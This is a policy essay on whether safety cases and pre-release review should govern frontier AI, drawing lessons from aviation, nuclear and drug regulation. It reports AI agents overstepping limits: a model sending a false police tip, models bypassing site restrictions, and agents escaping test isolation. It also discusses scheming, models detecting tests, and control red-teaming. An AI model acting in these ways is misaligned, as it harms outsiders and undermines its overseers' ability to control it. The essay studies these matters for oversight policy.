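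In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages, and the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police first heard of it from Anthropic in October.

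Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since the previous October, so a safety check before release would have come too early to catch this failure. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. But they happened during training, testing and internal use, when a rule that applies only at release does not protect outsiders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies.

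### Where a gate for AI would have to stand

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed regulatory checks both before training and before release in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Before a very large training run, a company would submit a safety case covering the expected capabilities and risks, security, and plans for testing. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run, as some recent bills would require. They would decide separately whether to allow release, using independent tests of the finished model.

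The July incident suggests another gate between these two. In the first phase of training, a language model mostly learns to predict text and has no tools. In later phases, developers often let it run programs and reward it for completing tasks. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during this later training. For many models, first exposure therefore comes when they first use tools, in training or in a test.

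| Gate | Main danger to outsiders after it | Evidence a developer could have |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Theft of the model, or escape during later training | A plan, results from smaller models, and tests of security, isolation and monitoring |
| Before first use of tools | The model breaks out and attacks other systems | Tests of the actual model without tools, and attempts by people and older models to break the isolation |
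| Before internal use | The model misuses its access to company systems or the internet | Results from isolated tests, and records of how often monitors caught misbehaviour |
| Before release | Errors and misuse on a large scale | Independent tests, the record of internal use, and a trial with a small group |

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, and Belfield notes that developers often discover a system's capabilities only after training it. At the first gate, regulators can demand little more than the FAA does before a first flight: what the company intends to do, where, and what will protect everyone else if it goes wrong. By the second gate, regulators can examine the model, but the company has spent heavily on it and will be reluctant to stop.

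Evidence about isolation also goes out of date. An aircraft doesn't search for a way out of its assigned area, but the July agents found weaknesses in their isolation that OpenAI had not known about. A barrier that held against one model may fail against a more capable one, so a developer would have to test it again for each large increase in capability. The developer would also have to show that people can stop a run in time. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could check this with an unannounced drill.

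These gates could work for models that people can still contain. If a training run might produce a system able to defeat any available isolation, the developer would need permission before that run, because evidence from later stages would arrive too late. Getting permission would then require an upper limit on the danger, like Konopinski's, that holds even under pessimistic assumptions. AI research still lacks such a limit.

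## Whether documented assurance has prevented accidents, and at what cost

Requiring developers to produce safety evidence before deployment is worthwhile only if that evidence prevents deaths at an acceptable cost. Aviation and nuclear power have both become very safe under such rules, but nobody knows how much the documentation contributed. Several famous disasters involved products that had already passed the required reviews.

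### The long-run record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who study airline safety, calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulators certified airliners throughout, so certification alone can't explain the 39-fold improvement. Engines became more reliable, simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and investigators published the causes of crashes. Some of the progress came from other kinds of regulation. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, the FAA made airlines install devices that warn pilots of rising ground, which saved lives without requiring anyone to argue that an aircraft was safe.

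The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total. Five large reactors have suffered severe core damage, in three accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The American target of one case per 10,000 reactor-years would imply two. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, and they provide little evidence of whether documented assurance prevents accidents. Fukushima's owner had analysed the danger from tsunamis, but planned for waves less than half as high as those that arrived in 2011.

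To isolate the effect of assurance, researchers would need similar products, some with the requirement and some without. The US Navy's submarine record comes fairly close. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, it started SUBSAFE, a programme that requires shipyards to produce evidence that everything keeping the sea out matches the approved design. The navy has not lost a certified submarine since, though the *Scorpion*, which did not have full certification, sank in 1968. At the old rate it would have lost about 21. But many of the early boats were primitive, and the navy improved its designs and training as well as its records.

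### The 737 MAX and the wrong hazard class

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

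Boeing had considered in advance what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by America's National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing classified this hazard as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The classification also let Boeing rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure would have forced a different design.

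The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement quickly, correct it with the ordinary controls, and switch off the stabilizer's motor if it continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the broken sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Another Lion Air crew had survived the same fault the day before the first crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the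 problem.

An independent reviewer might have questioned the simulator tests, but the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's engineers. They were responsible for 87% of the certification work by 2016, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The audit found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. In the December after that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

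The same audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee's Democratic staff took this as clear evidence that the whole regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The two crashes show that a company can complete every required step and still get a crucial premise wrong, but they can't prove that the whole system is flawed, because it has also certified many very safe aircraft.

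### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British military patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The pipe dated from around 1969 and the permanent refuelling system from about 1989, and for years nobody properly dealt with the danger of combining them.

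The Ministry of Defence had recently commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work between 2001 and 2004, and a ministry team finished it in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

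BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had deliberately not told the ministry how many there were. They included the fire hazard around the hot pipe, which the ministry's team later rated "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

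Boeing's engineers had tested an assumption badly, but the Nimrod team barely tested theirs, because they took it for granted that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. They started from that conclusion and filled in the paperwork to fit it, even though there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep using safety cases. He believed that a careful one would have found the fault and prevented the accident. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed services and their regulator, rather than the manufacturer, write them, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff. Many of his complaints had been made before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard that companies hired consultants to write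 their safety cases, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice.

### A small leak at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, shut down automatically after the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut. A misleading reading on another instrument led them to believe the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

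The safety analysis for such plants concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Emergency pumps able to cope with a large break could also cope with a small leak, as engineers reasoned, but a small leak develops slowly enough for confused people to intervene. A government risk study in 1975 had already concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large breaks. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made much the same mistake with a stuck valve, but the reactor was at low power and its core was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

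The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and the average dose to people nearby was tiny. Designers had included the building because they were worried about large pipe breaks. Their analysis missed the accident that happened, but the building it led them to include still protected the public.

### Rofecoxib and a harm that took years to prove

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999. It was easier on the stomach than older drugs, and about 20 million Americans took it. In 2000 a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Since nobody in the trial took a placebo, either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and Merck favoured the second explanation.

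A placebo-controlled trial confirmed in 2004 that rofecoxib increased cardiovascular risk. Each year, about 1.5 in 100 people taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.78 in 100 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

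The rule of three doesn't help with a harm like this, because people who don't take the drug also have heart attacks. Suppose a company gives 1,000 people the drug and 1,000 a placebo for a year. At the rates above, about 15 people on the drug and 8 on the placebo would have an event. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Researchers need more people or more time to detect the harm reliably, and the trials before approval were too small and too short.

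The evidence reasonably supported approval for short-term use. The mistakes were letting doctors rely on that evidence when millions of people took the drug for years, and then accepting a reassuring explanation of the warning sign without testing it. The FDA spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over a new label because it had no power to order one. Congress gave it that power in 2007.

### Whether safety cases encourage wishful thinking

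Failures like these can't show how often assurance works, because crashes that engineers prevent don't lead to public inquiries. But the failures do raise the question of whether some kinds of assurance make mistakes more likely.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the result a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safer.

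Leveson prefers that regulators require specific procedures. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that following a required process avoids confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. Ladkin (2014), in a reply also titled *NYTimes*, asked why the people who review civil aircraft on the FAA's behalf didn't "suffer from it in spades". Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that assessors work in much the same way under both systems, and that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to both.

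The 737 MAX crashes suggest that those reviewers sometimes suffer from confirmation bias. Boeing was following a required process but still had to choose what to simulate, and it chose a simpler emergency than the one the pilots faced. Leveson's criticism therefore applies to more than safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias. The obvious remedy is to pay somebody else to attack the argument, as Teller's committee did when it tried to think of an accident worse than the one in the designer's report.

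Peter Wilkinson, who helped the British government regulate North Sea oil platforms, says that good regulators already do this. Britain introduced safety cases for the platforms after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Leveson had claimed that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that this claim had no source and that North Sea data did not support it. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the new rules, so they can't show whether safety improved when the rules were introduced. Wilkinson also thought the navy's submarines were a poor model for an industry in which many companies run very different platforms.

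The available studies mostly record what people think of safety cases. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra that found good support for the view that the rules helped offshore companies find and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions were more mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

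Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the use of safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for the method's value poor. All three are researchers at the University of York, which developed much of the theory behind modern safety cases. The main review of the method's effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Experiments are difficult because few companies share their safety cases, and no company wants to pay for assuring the same product twice. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, so they think it more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. They want researchers to watch engineers at work and test rival explanations, including those unfavourable to safety cases.

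*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating the strength of an assurance argument would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

The claim that assurance requirements have made products safer is therefore unproven. It is plausible because writing an argument down makes people look at hazards they had ignored and gives outsiders something to criticize. In the Nimrod case, the first of these partly worked, because the engineers listed the fatal hazard, but nobody then challenged the argument.

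### Drugs that arrived late or never

An assurance requirement can also cause deaths by keeping useful products off the market. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect. It examined the 1962 law that made American companies prove their drugs worked. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more by missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

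Drug development also became slower and more expensive. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that by 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

Other economists soon challenged Peltzman's estimate, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment on his paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A basic problem with the estimate is that the number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide had made everyone more cautious. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the American law didn't apply, but the decline was smaller than in the United States. The law probably caused only part of the American decline.

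The benefits are disputed too. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review drugs it had approved on safety grounds alone, and it eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Patients who take an ineffective drug may miss a treatment that works.

Peltzman's result is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. He studied the cost of adding proof of effectiveness to a system that already required evidence of safety. Frances Kelsey used the older safety law to hold up thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA might eventually have approved thalidomide anyway, and quotes two drug researchers who thought the 1962 rules would not have kept it out either. If they are right, the expensive rules Congress passed in response to the thalidomide disaster would not have prevented it.

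Officials who approve drugs have a personal reason to be too strict. Newspapers can name the victims of a harmful drug that was approved, but not the people who died because a good one was delayed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard".

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be if regulators weighed the harm to patients from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting one that works. The usual test gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the working-paper version puts the best figure at 27.9%, because these patients lose much more if the FDA rejects a drug that works than if it approves one that doesn't. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best test was stricter than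 the usual one.

These figures depend on how one weighs side effects against the disease, and on how many of the drugs in trials work. But they make a good case against applying the same threshold everywhere. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers combine new results with earlier evidence. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first method the guidance proposes for setting the standard of success still ties it to the conventional false-positive rate.

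### Why American reactors became so expensive

American reactors became much more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s, while the NRC was adding safety rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames the rules. It calls it odd that supporters of nuclear power often play down the cost of regulation while opponents emphasise it.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 50 years of construction data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Changes in safety rules explained some of the increase in construction costs, but more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one.

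Regulators may still be partly responsible. A builder may need more supervisors because inspectors want more records, or because a rule changed during construction and workers had to tear out finished pipes. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* concludes that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from management problems and design decisions, and that nobody knows whether the extra rules were worth their cost. Some of the rules clearly had a reason. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables that controlled much of the safety equipment. The NRC then made plants improve their fire protection.

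Expensive reactors can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead. One widely used European estimate is that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate replacing it with coal would cause around 200 deaths a year. Cleaner coal plants would cause fewer, and a utility might not choose coal at all. But a regulator who counts only reactor accidents would miss these deaths.

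### How strict a review should be

Suppose one new product in ten is dangerous and nobody knows which. Each safe product saves 10 lives if the regulator allows it, and each dangerous one kills *H* people. A light review wrongly blocks 10% of safe products and misses 30% of dangerous ones. A strict review blocks 40% of safe products and misses only 5% of dangerous ones. The average number of lives saved per product is

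0.9 × (share of safe products allowed) × 10 − 0.1 × (share of dangerous products missed) × *H*

| Policy | *H* = 5 | *H* = 50 | *H* = 500 | *H* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 8.5 | 4.0 | −41.0 | −491.0 |
| Light review | 8.0 | 6.6 | −6.9 | −141.9 |
| Strict review | 5.4 | 5.2 | 2.9 | −19.6 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy moves from no review to a ban as the harm grows. The strict review becomes better than the light review when a dangerous product would kill more than 108 people, and a ban becomes better than the strict review when it would kill more than 1,080.

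Reversibility matters because it changes *H*. Suppose a defective product would kill 500 people if it stayed in use. If doctors or engineers would notice the defect and withdraw the product after a tenth of those deaths, *H* is 50 and the light review is best. If the harm can't be stopped, *H* is 500 and the strict review is best.

Strictness helps only if the review can find the dangerous products. A hypothetical review like the Nimrod's might block 40% of safe products because the paperwork is slow, but catch none of the dangerous ones. With *H* at 500, it would lose 44.6 lives per product, which is worse than having no review. That figure excludes any harm from the false sense of security that Haddon-Cave complained about.

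### Two lessons for AI

People who worry about overregulation can fairly cite this record. An AI tool that reads medical scans might save many lives, and a hospital can stop using it if it makes mistakes. Its regulator would face the same pressure as the FDA, because patients harmed by the tool could complain, while those who would have benefited from it would never know. The 1962 drug law suggests that requiring additional proof can do more harm than good, even when the original requirement was worthwhile. Since the evidence that safety documents prevent accidents is weak, a government should not make developers write thousands of pages on the assumption that more is safer.

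The same record supports strictness when a failure would be irreversible. Investigators could work out the most likely cause of the Nimrod fire, and Merck could withdraw rofecoxib, though both came too late for the victims. But developers could not correct an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. LeCun expects people to notice AI failures and fix them, which keeps *H* small, whereas Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure to kill everyone. The two could therefore agree on every number in the drug and reactor studies and still want opposite policies.

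If *H* is large enough, almost any product can look worth banning, however unlikely the disaster. So someone who wants strict rules for AI also has to argue that the catastrophe is reasonably likely, or at least that nobody can rule it out on grounds as good as those Konopinski's team gave for ruling out that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

Delay would still do harm in this case. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some patients will die while a regulator waits for better evidence. But a rejected developer can usually apply again, and a government can loosen a rule that proves too strict. Neither would be possible after the kind of failure Yudkowsky describes.

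## What a comparable requirement for AI developers would contain

A government can make an AI developer publish a plan, supply evidence or wait for permission. As of late 2026, European and American law requires the largest developers to do some planning and supply some evidence, but doesn't make them wait for a regulator to approve a model. Researchers have tried to work out what good evidence would look like, mostly by adapting the safety case.

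### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types.

1. Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer tries hard to get dangerous behaviour out of the model and fails.
2. Control: the model might be able to do great harm, but monitoring, isolation and limited access would stop it.
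3. Trustworthiness: the model could defeat those safeguards, but it would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.
4. Deference: an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust judges the system to be safe.

A developer can use the first argument only while its models are weak, and the second only while its safeguards are stronger than the model. An alignment plan is largely a plan for how the developer will make the third argument before the first two stop being valid.

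*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Marie Buhl and colleagues, 2024), an early policy proposal, states that a safety case needs an objective (such as a maximum level of risk), an argument, evidence, and a scope within which the claim holds. Companies could at first use safety cases for their own decisions, and governments might later require them.

Later work developed particular arguments in more detail. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, concerns a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret data. A red team, which attacks the safeguards, builds models that try to leak data in a copy of the company's systems, and the developer counts how often they succeed. This count is useful only if the red team got its models to perform as well as they could, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and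 the developer extrapolates cautiously. The second condition failed in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, because the company's monitoring system didn't cover the tests in which the agents escaped.

The trustworthiness argument is much harder to make. Buhl and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute outlined one in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). In debate training, two copies of a model argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner, in the hope that honest arguments are easier to defend. The argument depends on four claims: the model has become good at debating, good debaters are mostly honest, the model doesn't become much less honest after release, and the people using it can tolerate some mistakes. Nobody can yet establish all four. The sketch lists the open research problems behind them, so it is more like a preliminary safety report for a reactor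 than a finished safety case.

### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, think this literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the established practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation. That record does not support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use.

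Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In the established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they scrap the system. Most work on AI safety cases concerns the decision to release a finished model, and Clymer and colleagues explicitly limited themselves to that decision. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

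They also found mistakes in the arguments themselves. One published template uses a test result to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the result is enough. They also object to a suggestion that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for weak systems. They expect culture to matter more as systems become more capable, because a careless company then has more ways to do harm.

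One criticism by Feakins and colleagues is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues proposed that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. But that idea, which Haddon-Cave recommended after the Nimrod fire, was mostly a change of name and emphasis. Clymer and colleagues want somebody to argue the other side, which is still a good idea even if the name is confusing.

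The York alternative starts from a list of hazards. The developer removes those it can, reduces the likelihood or severity of the others, and records what remains in a hazard log. A named person then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. Its worked case splits the goal that a model does not lead to a catastrophe into two hazardous events. The first is that the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the second is that it is deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to have the intended aims. For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards.

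A model might learn dangerous facts about weapons from training data that are too vast to clean completely. The developer would therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, find that this works imperfectly, and add further safeguards. An outsider could follow each step and ask why the developer stopped there.

The same process works less well for deceptive alignment. As an example of reducing risk, Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But the rate could fall just as far if the model recognised that it was being tested. They also concede that the usual method of multiplying probability by severity fails for extinction, because the severity looks infinite. They suggest the British standard of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a company stop when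 further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But hardly any cost is grossly excessive when everyone's life is at stake, so this standard would give a developer little guidance on when to go ahead.

### The plans that companies have published

The three companies named in the 2022 challenge have all published something like a plan. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team meant to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and have it do much of the work. The plan had a deadline and a computing budget, so outsiders could see when it failed. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left.

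Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) is closer to the branching document that Bensinger had in mind. It describes what the company would do if alignment turned out to be easy, hard or practically impossible. In the last case, Anthropic would try to prove that the problem was unsolved and warn the world. The longest plan is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. They list their assumptions in a separate section, including that AI will improve without sudden large jumps relative to the effort put in. They propose training models to have the right aims, with monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. They present the plan as a research agenda with many unsolved problems.

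These are real answers to the challenge, and DeepMind's is a good one because a reader can see that the plan would be in trouble if capabilities jumped. But for the most part, the documents don't give anyone outside the company the power to delay the work if an assumption fails or a problem stays unsolved.

The companies put their firmer commitments into separate safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Several of these frameworks once included promises to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped such promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

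Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six failed. The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, whose higher grades reflect their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but entirely inadequate. Another objected to relying on interpretability because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

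The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and a letter grade averaged over seven people is a rough measure. The finding about strategy is also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's paper, unless the panel meant a strategy the company has committed to following. In that stricter sense the panel has a point, because it couldn't tell, for example, which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

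### Anthropic's argument and METR's answer

The closest thing to a published assurance argument about alignment comes from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic now publishes such reports regularly. The misalignment argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, consists of eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

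Four weaker claims support the one about unnoticed misalignment. They concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed adversarially, the particular training these models had, and the results of alignment tests. How much the four add up to depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If they are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of

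3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

If all four depend on Anthropic's ability to spot a model that behaves well only when watched, the factor could be close to three. Anthropic lists a version of this worry among the report's limitations, namely that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, which in Clymer's terms is an inability argument. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

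Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that their review was fairly light. It drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is inadequate. A regulator that treated Anthropic as the NRC treated Oklo would probably send the report back, even if its staff thought the models were harmless.

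METR also examined what Anthropic's February report says about AI doing AI research, and found in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR took them into account in an updated review. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had revised it since its previous report. A reactor company may also propose its own safety criteria, as TerraPower did, but it can't change them later without the NRC.

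### What the law demands

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; signing the code is optional | A plan, and evidence sent to a regulator |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published plan, and summaries of evidence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | A published plan, and reports of incidents |
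| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside audits |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | A duty of care, with a government power to block releases |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Proposed by the Future of Life Institute on 4 December | Independent tests before use, and some bans |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Proposed | A prohibition |

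The European rules come closest to requiring an assurance argument. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose to society. The code of practice is an optional way to comply, much like DO-178C in aviation. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. Loss of control is one of the risks the report must cover. The company doesn't need the office's approval before release, although the European Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

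Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The RAISE Act is similar. An earlier version of that act would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped this prohibition.

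A company that must follow whatever it publishes has an incentive to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, accuses the company of writing a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding about internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both this framework and the weakening of the main policy as necessary for flexibility. An aircraft maker has less room to weaken its commitments because its regulator reads the plan and can reject it.

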